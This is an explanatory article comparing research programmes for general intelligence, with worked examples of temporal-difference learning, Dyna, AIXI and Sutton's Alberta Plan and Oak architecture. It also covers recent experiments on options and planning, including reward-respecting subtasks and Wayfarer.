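# Learning and planning as routes to general intelligence: how the research agendas compare

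## What learning and planning mean for an artificial agent

Several AI research programmes start from the view that general intelligence will come from agents, which are systems that receive observations, choose actions and learn from the results. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, leads work on the Alberta Plan, a programme for agents that never stop learning. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at Google DeepMind, aims to reach superintelligence through trial and error, without data made by people. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, wants machines to learn how the world behaves, largely by watching it, and then use that knowledge to choose their actions. Most of the industry, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, instead trains language models, which are large neural networks that learn to predict text written by people, and then improves them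 with reinforcement learning (RL), which is trial and error with a reward for success.

People in all these camps share a vocabulary, mostly from RL. An agent learns when its experience changes what it will do or predict. It plans when it works out the results of possible actions before taking them, or uses such calculations to improve its later behaviour. Much of the disagreement is about what an agent should do by learning and what it should do by planning.

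### The agent loop

At every time step the agent receives an observation and a reward, and responds with an action, which may affect the next observation and reward. The reward is a single number, and the agent's task is to make the long-run total large. (The "reward hypothesis", which holds that one number can express every goal, is disputed.) In *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022) use "experience" to mean only these observations, actions and rewards, and expect an agent to learn entirely from them.

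*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates the loop with a coin game. A player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins land, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its action in a given situation. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head. If the coins are biased, an agent that keeps count will eventually discover the bias and change its guess.

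The coin game is easy in one respect, because a guess has no effect on the next toss. In a second example from Legg and Hutter, the agent's choices affect what happens next. An agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward or climb for none. From the top it always slides down, for a larger reward. Although all rewards halve with each step, climbing and then sliding earns more than five times as much as resting for two steps, but an agent that considers only the next reward never climbs.

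To compare such courses of action one needs a measure of the whole future. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, usually with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount, a number between 0 and 1. At a discount of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 ten steps ahead counts as about 0.42, and one a hundred steps ahead as about 0.004. The choice of discount can change which of two agents ranks higher. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 at every step, while another explores for 80 steps, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 at every step. After 100 steps the first has earned 90 in total and the second 36. After 1,000 steps the first has earned 900 and the second 936. Which agent is better depends on how far ahead one chooses to count, and that choice can't be derived mathematically.

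A value function estimates the return an agent can expect from a given situation. The top of the slide has a high value even though reaching it brings no reward, so an agent that follows the value function will climb. A world model is learned and predicts what follows from an action. In this case, it predicts that climbing leads to the top and that sliding down from there brings a reward. An agent can act well with a value function and no model, or it can use a model to calculate the values.

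### One step of learning, in numbers

Temporal-difference learning lets an agent learn the value of a situation without waiting until the end to add up the rewards. Waiting for the total and averaging over many attempts is the more obvious method, but it is slow, and it does not work at all for an agent whose task has no natural end. Temporal-difference learning is one of the contributions for which Richard Sutton is best known. The Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute's profile, *Richard S. Sutton*, lists it beside the 2024 Turing Award, which he shared with Andrew Barto for their work on reinforcement learning.

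The method corrects each estimate as soon as the next step has happened:

new value = old value + α × (reward + γ × value of next situation − old value)

The step size α (alpha) sets how far a single event can move the estimate. Suppose a robot looking for its charging dock is in a corridor that it values at 0.5. It moves forward, receives a reward of 0, and reaches a doorway that it values at 1. With a discount of 0.9, this gives a new estimate of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the corridor, which is 0.4 higher than the old one. With a step size of 0.1, the robot corrects a tenth of this error, raising the corridor's value from 0.5 to 0.54.

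The robot has already learned something before finding the dock. Similarly, a driver who expected a half-hour trip but has spent 25 minutes in a jam can revise the estimate before reaching home. But the robot's correction relies on another estimate, which may be wrong. If the doorway's true value is 0.3, the error in its estimate will carry over to the corridor's until visits to the doorway correct it. For agents that keep a separate table entry for each situation, mathematicians have proved that repeated corrections lead to the true values, provided the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. Most of these proofs do not extend to large neural networks, on which nearly all current systems rely.

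### Planning with a stored model

The robot has learned from its trip down the corridor only once. Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, described a family of designs, named Dyna, that learn from the same experience repeatedly. A Dyna agent applies one learning process alternately to the world and to a learned model of the world. After each real step, it corrects its values as above and records the result in the model, in this case that moving forward from the corridor led to the doorway with a reward of 0. Then, while there is time, it draws recorded steps from the model and applies the same correction to them as if they had just occurred.

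If the robot replays the corridor step four times while its value for the doorway stays at 1, each replay closes another tenth of the remaining gap between the corridor's value and 0.9. The corridor's value rises from 0.54 to 0.576, 0.608, 0.638 and finally about 0.66, without the robot moving. Planning in Dyna is learning from imagined experience, using the same rule as for real experience.

Planning by replaying past experience can greatly reduce how much new experience an agent needs. In a standard demonstration, a Dyna agent has to find its way through a maze of 47 squares. Without replay, it needs about 25 runs to come close to the best route. With five replayed steps for every real one, it needs about five runs, and with fifty it needs three. The extra computation is worthwhile wherever experience is slow or dangerous to collect.

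But a model can also be wrong, and then planning does harm. In a variant of the maze, a shortcut opens after the agent has learned a longer route. The plain Dyna agent never finds it. Its model contains no shortcut, so the more it plans, the less likely it is to try other routes. A modified agent finds the shortcut because it adds a small imaginary reward to actions it has not tried for a long time. Planning cannot replace exploration, which means trying actions whose results are uncertain, and every programme that relies on a learned model has to address this.

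Dyna plans in the background, improving stored values ahead of time so that the agent only has to look them up when it acts. Lookahead search begins when the agent has to choose an action. The agent uses its model to build a tree of possible futures from its current state, estimates the values of the states at the ends of the branches, carries those estimates back to the root, and takes the action with the highest estimated value. For the robot in the corridor, looking one step ahead immediately gives the forward move a value of 0.9, whereas four replays had raised the stored value only to 0.66. In its simplest form, though, the search discards its results after each move, so the agent must repeat the work the next time it is in the corridor.

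Chess programs have long chosen their moves by lookahead. AlphaGo, which in 2016 beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles at Go, used a variety named Monte Carlo tree search: the program simulates many continuations of the game and spends further simulations on the moves that have turned out well so far. Deeper search makes the choice depend less on errors in the value function. It also takes time, which a chess clock allows and a busy road may not. Sutton and colleagues therefore give the agent a fast policy that must produce an action at every step, with planning running behind it whenever there is capacity to spare. Until planning has improved the policy, the agent can make a harmless temporary move, much as a chess player does when still unsure. (They also want the model to predict the outcome of "options", whole stretches of behaviour that the agent treats as single long actions.)

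### What the camps mean by general intelligence

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. Sutton has adopted this definition. The Alberta Plan, which he wrote with colleagues, gives it a technical form by describing the problem of AI as maximising reward through continual sensing and acting, with limited computation and perhaps in the presence of other agents.

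Legg and Hutter start from nearly the same idea, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

The left side, Υ (upsilon), is the universal intelligence of an agent π. E is the set of all environments, including random ones, whose behaviour a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, which is the "ability to achieve goals". K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of about a thousandth and a 20-bit one about a millionth. To score well, an agent must do well in very many environments,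 and above all in simple ones.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low on this measure, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, follows the table nine times in ten, and otherwise acts at random. The learner plays terrible chess, but it picks up simple regularities in any environment.

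The preference for simple environments is the most contestable part of the formula. Legg and Hutter defend it with Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. For example, people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial that fits all four numbers gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and performance in decisions but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The objection has some force, since the environments people care about may not be the ones with short programs. But without some weighting, a sum over infinitely many environments has no meaning, and any other weighting would need a defence too.

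AI companies tend to define their goal by its economic effect. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This kind of definition is easier to test, because one can give a system real jobs and look at the results. But a system that acquired all its skills in training and can learn nothing afterwards could meet it. For Legg and Hutter, solving a hard problem at once reflects experience, and intelligence is the speed at which an agent adapts. On their view, a young child may be highly intelligent and still unable to hold a job. Researchers who disagree about how close AGI is may agree about what current systems can do, but disagree about whether to measure economic performance or speed of adaptation.

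### The ideal agent that no computer can run

Marcus Hutter had described the agent that would get the highest intelligence score before he and Shane Legg published their measure of intelligence. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) begins by supposing that computing power is unlimited. Perfect chess then becomes trivial, since a program can examine every possible game, but driving a car does not, because nobody has stated precisely what the problem is. Hutter offers this theoretical agent, named AIXI, as the missing statement.

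AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards, and drops those that conflict with what it has seen so far. It weights the rest by length, halving the weight for every extra bit. Then it calculates the average reward, weighted across the remaining programs, for every possible way of acting up to its horizon. It takes the first action of the best one, observes the result, and starts over. Dropping and reweighting the programs is learning, comparing the ways of acting is planning, and AIXI does both exhaustively.

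No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to run every program, including those that never finish, and no general procedure can identify those. Hutter also gives a bounded version, AIXItl, which does at least as well as any other agent whose program has at most *l* bits and takes at most time *t* per step. Its computation time grows as *t* × 2^*l*, and 2^*l* is already about 10³⁰ for programs of 100 bits, which are far too short to do anything interesting.

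Even as an ideal, AIXI has a flaw that bears on every agent that learns by acting. It depends on the choice of reference machine, the programming language in which program length is measured. For pure prediction this choice hardly matters, because changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI has no such protection. They constructed a starting belief under which any departure from an arbitrarily chosen policy leads to zero reward forever. As long as that policy yields even a little reward, AIXI follows it and never gathers the evidence that would refute the belief. A suitable choice of machine can bring AIXI's score on the Legg-Hutter measure arbitrarily close to the minimum, and the score of any computable policy arbitrarily close to the maximum.

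The machines in these proofs are contrived, but no one has found a principled way to choose a natural one. Extra exploration helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a time as if it were true. The proofs show in pure theory the same problem as the maze with the shortcut, which is that an agent that acts can avoid the data that would correct its beliefs. An agent that only predicts doesn't have this problem, because its beliefs don't affect the data it receives.

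Researchers still use AIXI as a reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose co-authors include Legg and Hutter, places "Universal AI" at the far end of a scale that runs from human-level AGI through superintelligence, which it describes informally as a system more capable than large organisations of people. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) addresses the practical question of how to approximate an ideal that is out of reach. The goal is well defined once the reference machine is fixed, but how to approximate it remains open. A designer can have the agent consider fewer possible worlds, look less far ahead, or start with better assumptions. Training on human text can be seen as providing a very rich set of starting assumptions. Each of the research programmes approximates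 the ideal in a different way.

### The claim of "The Bitter Lesson"

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay now cited on all sides of the debate, claims that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of more computation have ultimately been the most effective, by a large margin. Sutton attributes this to the steady fall in the price of computing. Within one project, a researcher's computing power is roughly fixed, and building in human knowledge is the quickest way to improve a system. Over a somewhat longer time, computing power grows enormously, and the built-in knowledge starts to get in the way.

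Sutton's evidence is historical. The program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later, with learning from self-play added to search. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, and deep learning then relied even less on such knowledge. In computer vision, networks that learn their own features replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Sutton concludes that search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale without limit, and that designers should build in only the means of discovery, not what people have already discovered.

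The essay describes those four fields well but is weaker as a general law. All four have a clear measure of success and either plentiful data or a perfect simulator, and an agent in the physical world may have neither. The vision example also supports the lesson only in part. Sutton himself notes that the winning networks kept convolution, a structure that people designed to treat all parts of an image alike, so some human knowledge evidently scales quite well. Sutton and his critics still argue about whether language models confirm the lesson because they rely on computation or violate it because they rely on human text.

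What the essay calls search is close to what this field calls planning, so the two methods the essay favours, search and learning, are the two halves of AIXI. The main research programmes give these methods different weight and draw the inputs for them from different sources. Smaller efforts in evolutionary search, program synthesis and brain-based designs make other choices.

| Programme | Source of data | Role of reward | Role of planning |
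|---|---|---|---|
| Alberta Plan (Sutton and colleagues) | The agent's own experience, throughout its life | Defines the agent's ultimate goal | Continual, in the background, with a learned model |
| Silver's programme | The agent's own experience, without human data | Drives all learning | Important; his game-playing systems joined learned values to lookahead |
| LeCun's world models | Mostly video and other sensory recordings, with some interaction | Small; a built-in cost to minimise largely takes its place | Central; lookahead in a learned model at the moment of choice |
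| Language models with RL | Human text first, then the model's own attempts at tasks | Second stage; improves a model that already has broad knowledge | Mostly implicit, in written reasoning before an answer or action |

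## The Alberta Plan and the Oak architecture

The Alberta Plan is a research plan for understanding intelligence, not building products. Sutton and colleagues wrote it in 2022 for their own groups in Alberta and like-minded researchers elsewhere. They focus on gaps in current understanding and set aside applications of existing techniques. The proposed agents start out as simple as possible and live for a long time in a world far more complex than themselves. Any complexity they develop must come from interacting with that world. Their designers would therefore build in almost no knowledge, and most of the plan concerns the mechanisms an agent would need to acquire knowledge itself.

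In the Alberta Plan, Sutton and his colleagues expect to keep the general vision, but they call the list of steps towards it a draft and warn that the last steps will probably change most. One of those last steps, Oak (short for "options and knowledge"), has since become the main subject of Sutton's lectures, and his new company is named after it.

### Four commitments

Under the plan, an agent learns only from its own ordinary experience, without special training sets, human help or access to the hidden workings of the world, such as the exact object positions stored in a simulator. Sutton and colleagues don't deny that human input can improve performance, but they leave it out because, as "The Bitter Lesson" argues, such methods typically don't scale with computing power. Of the plan's four commitments, this one probably gives up the most, since human input is the most easily available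 large source of knowledge.

The second commitment, "temporal uniformity", means that the agent runs the same algorithms at every time step. It has no training phase and no period in which rewards count for more than usual. A language model whose weights are fixed after deployment breaks this rule, and so does a robot that practises at night under special rewards and works by day. If the agent invents subtasks for itself, the process that invents them must also run at every time step. Sutton and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is partly a self-imposed constraint to narrow the range of possible designs, and that some exceptions may prove worthwhile.

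Third, the Alberta Plan favours methods that keep improving as computing gets cheaper, which it identifies as learning and search. But computing power is always limited, and the more of it an agent has, the more its performance depends on using it well. The plan calls for short time steps so that the agent can react quickly, even though the agent will often not have time to find the best action within a step.

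Finally, the plan treats other intelligent agents as part of the environment. The agent receives the same kinds of signals from another agent as from an object such as a staircase, but the other agent may change its behaviour in response. The agent therefore has to learn to communicate, cooperate and compete. In one special case, the other agent is a person whom the machine assists, such as the wearer of a prosthetic arm.

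Many researchers would accept one or two of these commitments, but holding all four is unusual. Sutton and colleagues acknowledge this, describing current practice as focused on offline learning, prepared training sets, human assistance and unlimited computation.

### The base agent

The plan starts from a standard four-part design, which is expected to change. The parts communicate through the "state", the agent's running summary of its past. The agent needs this summary because a single observation rarely contains enough information. For example, two stretches of corridor may look identical to a robot's camera, so the robot has to remember its last few turns to tell them apart.

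Perception updates the state after each observation. The reactive policies turn the state into behaviour. A primary policy picks the actual actions to gain reward, while other policies may have other objectives. Each policy has a value function, which the agent uses to improve that policy. The fourth part is the transition model, the plan's name for a world model. It takes a state and an action (or an option) and predicts the resulting state and reward. Since the model works with states rather than raw observations, the robot only has to predict what its state keeps, not every pixel its camera will record.

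Perception and the primary policy are enough to make a minimal agent. They run in the foreground at every step, along with the value functions, while planning runs in the background.

Sutton and colleagues consider the learning of values and policies the best understood of these parts and perception the least. Most working examples of perception are fixed designs, such as giving an Atari-playing program the last four frames of the game. Perception summarizes the past as a state, which every other part takes as input, so a poor summary would make all of them work less well.

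### The twelve steps

The Alberta Plan begins with a learner far simpler than an intelligent agent. In Step 1, the learner receives an endless series of examples, each a list of numbers (the features) with a desired output, and predicts the output as a weighted sum of the features. The true weights drift, so the learner has to keep updating its own. A program that predicts electricity demand from the temperature and the hour would face this problem if households kept installing heat pumps. The features stay fixed in this step. The learner has to work out how quickly to adjust each weight, with large adjustments for relevant features and small ones for the rest, without relying on an expert's settings.

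In Step 2, the learner also creates features by combining existing ones. It can store only a limited number, so it must decide which to drop and how long to keep a new feature before judging it.

Steps 3 and 4 repeat all this for a learner whose observations form a continuous stream. In Step 3, the agent learns to predict other signals as well as reward. A "general value function" estimates the future total of any signal, such as the current a robot's motors will draw before it reaches the door. Features now have to include traces of earlier signals, so the agent also starts to construct its own state in this step. Step 4 adds actions, starting with problems in which a choice has no later consequences, like picking among slot machines, and working up to sequences of decisions with features the agent finds itself.

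An agent that never stops has no final score, so Steps 5 and 6 of the plan replace the discounted return with the average reward per time step. The previous section compared an agent that quickly settles for 0.9 per step with one that explores for 80 steps and then earns 1.0. If both run forever, the explorer has the higher average, because the effect of its 80 poor steps shrinks toward zero. Many standard test problems are split into short episodes with a reset after each, and the plan calls for converting them into versions that continue without resets.

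Through Step 6, the agent has no world model. Step 7 develops planning for average reward, starting with small problems in which every state has its own table entry. Step 8 combines the earlier steps into a first complete prototype, a descendant of Dyna whose model predicts a single step ahead. Sutton and colleagues expect this prototype to be weak and perhaps "not all that impressive". Step 9 deals with "search control", the choice of which states the planner should reconsider first. Step 10 adds options, and Step 11 is Oak.

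Step 12 is "intelligence amplification", in which one agent helps another to decide faster and better. Sutton and colleagues imagine a first version that mainly supplies predictions, which they compare to an external cerebellum, and a second that also plans, which they compare to an external cortex. They expect this work and robotics to run alongside the other steps.

A complete agent needs effective parts, but researchers can't be sure which parts it needs until they have built one. The Alberta Plan therefore proposes working on the parts and the whole agent in parallel, accepting some wasted effort, and tackling the hardest issues as early as possible, each in the simplest setting where it arises. This is why continual learning and the search for good features come up in the first two steps, which involve no actions, delayed rewards or world models. Problems are easier to diagnose there,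 because a researcher can inspect the weights in a weighted sum of twenty features, while a robot's loss of old skills could come from any of a dozen interacting components.

The risk in this approach is that a solution to the simple problem may not carry over to the hard one. For example, most convergence proofs for temporal-difference learning hold for tables but not for large neural networks. Much recent progress in AI has also come from the opposite approach, building large systems that worked before anyone could explain them. Sutton still holds his view, and in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 podcast interview, he describes Step 2 as continual deep learning and as almost the most important step, because it would let an agent keep its world model up to date. The second half of the plan would then supply the right abstractions for that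 model.

### From a feature to a plan

These abstractions are mostly options. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, extended the usual notion of an action to include them. An option consists of a policy and a rule for stopping, so "go to the charging dock" can be an option just as "move forward one cell" is an action. A plan for a trip across a city would be too long to be practical if it were made of single motor commands, but with options an agent can compare a few long courses of action.

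Designers have usually supplied the options by hand, but Oak is meant to produce them from the agent's own features. Suppose the robot of the previous section has combined older features into a new one that is high when the robot is next to its dock. If this feature helps predict reward, the agent sets itself the subtask of making it high. It learns an option that solves the subtask, either by practising or from experience gathered while doing other things. It then learns a model of the option, which predicts where the robot will be when the option stops and how much reward it will have collected by then. The planner can now treat "go to the dock" as a single move. If that move never proves useful in planning, the agent deletes the option, its model and the subtask, and uses the space for another feature.

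The middle part of this sequence, from subtask through option and model to planning, is called STOMP. Its benefit comes in the last step. For example, the robot might be in a corridor of ten cells with the dock just beyond the tenth. Entering the dock brings a reward of 1, all other moves bring 0, and the discount is 0.9. The robot has an accurate model of single moves, but its stored values are all 0. It plans in sweeps, recalculating each cell's value once, from the first cell to the tenth. The first sweep changes only cell 10, the only cell one move from the reward, and raises its value to 1. The second sweep raises cell 9 to 0.9, and the third raises cell 8 to 0.81. Cell 1 doesn't reach its correct value of 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, until the tenth sweep.

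With an option for walking to the dock, one sweep is enough. The planner uses this rule:

V(s) ← the largest value, over all actions and options o, of r(s, o) + Σ p(s′ | s, o) V(s′)

V(s) is the value of state s, r(s, o) is the discounted reward the agent expects to collect while option o runs, and p(s′ | s, o) is the probability that the option ends in state s′, discounted by how long it takes to get there. For cell 1 and the dock option, r is 0.39 and nothing follows the arrival, so one calculation gives the correct value. The other nine cells also get their correct values in the first sweep.

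The example somewhat overstates the advantage of options. A planner that swept backwards from cell 10 would also finish in one pass, and Step 9 is about finding such an order. The right order is obvious in a corridor but not in a building with many branching routes. The robot also had to learn the option and its model beforehand, which is wasted effort if it walks the corridor only once. Options are worth learning when the agent can use them repeatedly, especially when its goals or values change while the layout of the building stays the same.

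### Subtasks that respect the reward

Under the planning rule, an option affects planning only if it gives the largest value in at least one state, so it should collect plenty of reward on the way and stop somewhere valuable. Many earlier methods for discovering options did not account for the reward collected on the way. They picked a bottleneck, such as a doorway, and trained an option to get there by the shortest path.

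Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose subtasks that keep the original reward and add a bonus for stopping when a chosen feature is high. For feature *i*, the agent looks for the policy and stopping rule that maximise the expected value of

R₁ + γR₂ + … + γ^(K−1) R_K + γ^(K−1) zᵢ(S_K)

Here R₁ to R_K are the ordinary rewards up to step K, when the option stops, and S_K is the state it stops in. The stopping value zᵢ is

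zᵢ(s) = v̂(s) + (w̄ᵢ − wᵢ) xᵢ(s)

The agent's current estimate of the value of state s is v̂(s), a weighted sum of the state's features. The strength of feature *i* in that state is xᵢ(s), and the feature's current weight is wᵢ. The "bonus weight" w̄ᵢ is one of the highest values that wᵢ takes over time. An option stops as soon as the stopping value is at least as large as the estimated value of continuing.

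The dock illustrates the difference between the two weights. Being at the dock might add only 0.1 to a state's value when the robot's battery is full, but 1 when it is nearly empty. Suppose the battery is full and the agent gives the state at the dock a total value of 0.3. The stopping value there is 0.3 + (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 1.2, so the subtask is worth solving even though the robot doesn't need to charge yet. The option and its model are then ready by the time the battery runs low. If the weight never changed, the agent could learn the dock's value once and would not need to prepare for a change.

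To test the idea, Sutton, Machado and colleagues built a small world of 72 cells divided into two rooms joined by a hallway. Reaching the goal in the far room gives a reward of 1, but the direct path from the start to the hallway crosses a patch where each step gives a reward of -1. The best route goes round the patch and, with a discount factor of 0.99, gives a return of about 0.843. An option trained to find the shortest path to the hallway goes straight through the patch, while the reward-respecting option goes round it.

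The planner eventually found the best policy with either option, and also with single actions alone. Planning with the reward-respecting option took far fewer look-ahead calculations than the other two methods. Planning with the shortest-path option took more than planning with no option, because it gave the planner five possibilities to examine in each state instead of four, and the fifth was rarely a good choice.

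The size of the bonus matters, but it doesn't need to be exact. The results above used a bonus weight of 1. With a weight of 10, planning was still faster than with the shortest-path option. At 100, the bonus outweighs the negative rewards along the way, so the agent takes the shortest path again. A weight of 0.1 gave the fastest start but slower progress later.

In a second test, the agent moved through four rooms, and its moves went in the intended direction only two times in three. Sutton and colleagues compared four kinds of option. Planning was again fastest with reward-respecting options, followed by shortest-path options and then "eigenoptions", which lead the agent along the main directions in which its world extends. Planning was slowest with options from the option-critic, a method that adjusts options directly to increase reward. The option-critic had learned good behaviour along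 the agent's usual routes, but its options looked close to random in much of the rest of the world.

Planning with single actions started slowly but ended with slightly higher scores than the other methods. The researchers doubt that this lead is significant, because the scores were the planner's own estimates and several exceeded the highest possible value. The options made planning faster but did not improve the final plan.

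The experiments support the fairly narrow claim that reward-respecting subtasks produce better options for planning. They do not show that an agent saves effort overall, because the comparison left out the effort of learning the options and models. In the two-room world, the agent wandered at random for about 20,000 steps before its model was good enough for near-optimal planning. The researchers also chose the hallways as targets themselves and ran the stages of STOMP one after another, whereas Oak requires them all to run at once.

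### What Oak adds

In STOMP, information flows from features to subtasks, options, models and plans. Oak also feeds judgements of usefulness back the other way, so success or failure in planning affects which options the agent keeps and which features it ranks highly. A change of features then changes everything built on them. *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of Sutton's 2025 NeurIPS talk, lists three special properties: every component learns continually, every weight has its own learned step size, and the agent keeps creating abstractions by constructing features and then applying STOMP to them.

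In an earlier version of the talk, also in 2025, he divided the architecture into eight processes that run in parallel. As the blogger galtay summarises them, the agent learns its main policy and value function, generates new features from old ones, ranks the features, creates a subtask for each highly ranked one, learns to solve the subtasks, learns models of the resulting options, plans with the models, and keeps records of how useful everything has been. The cycle has no fixed top level. Once the robot can reach the dock reliably, features that combine "at the dock" with other things can become the basis of new subtasks, which can lead to further ones for as long as computing power allows.

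At MIT in May 2026, Sutton illustrated this with a video of a baby moving from toy to toy. As The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports, he described the baby as setting itself problems, such as getting a toy to make its sound again. No designer could build in all these problems beforehand. He also said that the core of a generally intelligent agent might fit in about five pages of code.

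The 2022 plan also includes an "option keyboard". Each key stands for the option that attains one feature, and the agent can press several keys together, as a chord, to combine their behaviours. A robot might press the keys for "at the dock" and "holding the parcel" together. Sutton and colleagues sketch two ways to make this work. The agent could learn each option separately and blend them in fixed proportions, or it could treat each chord as a separate subtask and learn to make the sum of the features high when it stops. The first method takes less computation, but blending two good behaviours can easily produce a bad one, for instance when one option goes left round a pillar and the other goes right.

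Some researchers think Oak's design conflicts with Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson". The podcast TalkRL recorded several of them after Sutton's first Oak talk in 2025. Jake Beck found it odd that Sutton warned against building in structure and then proposed a lot of it. Beck would rather train a network with memory on very many tasks and let planning and model-building emerge, as he thinks they already have in language models. Alex Goldie agreed that an agent may need these abilities, but argued that designers should only make sure their system can develop them.

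Sutton defends Oak on the grounds that it contains methods for finding things out and no facts about any particular world. That is consistent with the essay, which names search and learning as the things to build in. It doesn't fully answer Beck, because options and subtasks are also people's ideas about how minds work, and computer vision researchers once had convincing ideas about edges. But Beck's alternative, as he says, moves most of the learning into a long phase before deployment, which Sutton's whole programme is meant to avoid. The two sides could test their disagreement by giving both kinds of agent the same computing power and one long stream of experience.

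### Where the features come from

The main objection to Oak concerns its first stage. Every later stage depends on good features, and nobody has specified how the agent should generate them. In the gridworlds, the researchers picked out the hallways. An agent in a kitchen would have to derive a feature like "the kettle is full" from camera images before it could make that a goal. Sutton acknowledged this gap in his MIT lecture, where he named feature generation and continual learning as unsolved problems, according to The Tech. He told the audience that he could not show large-scale examples of Oak, mainly because reliable continual learning doesn't exist yet. His key for rating progress on Oak's eight processes, which galtay reproduces, includes the entry "Lots of ideas, but no specific proposal".

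Sutton proposes that an agent find abstractions through a procedure he calls generate and test. He argues that the right abstractions depend on the agent's world and can't be known in advance, so the agent should propose many candidates, test them and keep the useful ones. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, he says that following gradients, the standard way of training neural networks, is too slow for this because a gradient only moves a feature in a direction already known to help. He wants a method that proposes new units without such guidance. His example is continual backpropagation, an algorithm that keeps adding units with random weights to a network as it trains and relies on ordinary training to identify which are worth keeping.

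This account covers testing features in more detail than generating them. An agent with 1,000 features can form almost 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples, hardly any of which will be meaningful. Testing whether a feature is good for planning is also slow, because the agent has to pose the subtask, learn the option and its model, and then see whether the planner ever uses them. In Oak, the agent can speed this up by learning about many options at once from the same experience, and by dropping a feature early if it doesn't even help with prediction. It isn't yet known whether that is enough in a space this large, because the evidence so far comes from much smaller problems.

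Other methods can produce features. One of the most impressive recent results in this area still relies on gradients, and it comes from Sutton's university.

### The parts that exist

*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) presents Wayfarer, an agent that turns learned features into options while it plays. Marlos Machado also worked on the gridworld experiments. Wayfarer scores every game screen on several scales. It adjusts the scales so that scores change as little as possible from one moment to the next, while keeping the scales different from each other. In a world of two rooms joined by a door, the smoothest scale gives low scores in one room and high scores in the other, because the agent seldom crosses between them. For each scale, Wayfarer learns one option that raises the score and one that lowers it. Following these options takes the agent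 to places that random button-pressing would rarely reach.

A countdown timer also changes slowly, but nothing the agent does can affect it. Wayfarer therefore also trains its features to reveal which action the agent took between two screens, which favours things the agent can control. The agent separately learns from the game's real reward when to use an option and when to press a single button.

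Lintunen and Machado tested Wayfarer on ten Atari games in which progress has been slow, using 200 million frames per run. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human score, its median was 0.69 and its mean 0.54. It beat two strong agents of the same general kind and matched DreamerV3, which learns from imagined experience and plays several copies of the game at once. In a shorter comparison of 100 million frames, the median score was 2.5 times as high with options as without them, and the mean was 1.2 times as high.

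In individual games, the gain can be traced to particular options. Only 6% of the way through training, a single option in *Private Eye* led the detective to a gun that would otherwise take about 600 correct decisions in a row to reach. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent used options learned in the first room to climb down ladders and avoid skulls in rooms it had never seen. But no agent scored above zero in *Pitfall!*, although Wayfarer found options that could cross its puddles and holes.

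Wayfarer covers roughly the first half of Oak. It constructs features, turns them into subtasks and learns options, all at the same time and from a single stream of experience. It has no models of its options and doesn't plan with them, which Lintunen and Machado leave to future work. The number of options is fixed, and the agent never discards one as useless. The options also ignore the game's reward. They derive from the eigenoptions that did poorly in the four-room test, which suggests that the best kind of option depends on its use. Options that respect the reward help a planner that already knows where rewards are, but in *Montezuma's Revenge* an agent may play for a very long time before it finds any.

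Other groups have worked on related problems. *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris, 2026) addresses the problem that most discovered options aim at one complete state of the world, such as standing at an exact spot with an exact object in hand. Such an option is useful almost nowhere else, and an agent soon has more of them than it can handle. The paper's algorithm picks out a few relevant features for each goal and lets the rest vary, and it explored quickly in three image-based worlds with rare rewards. This is close to Oak's idea of attaining a single feature and is good evidence for it. *OptionZero* (2025) presents a system designed to discover options without predefined ones or expert demonstrations, and to use them during planning.

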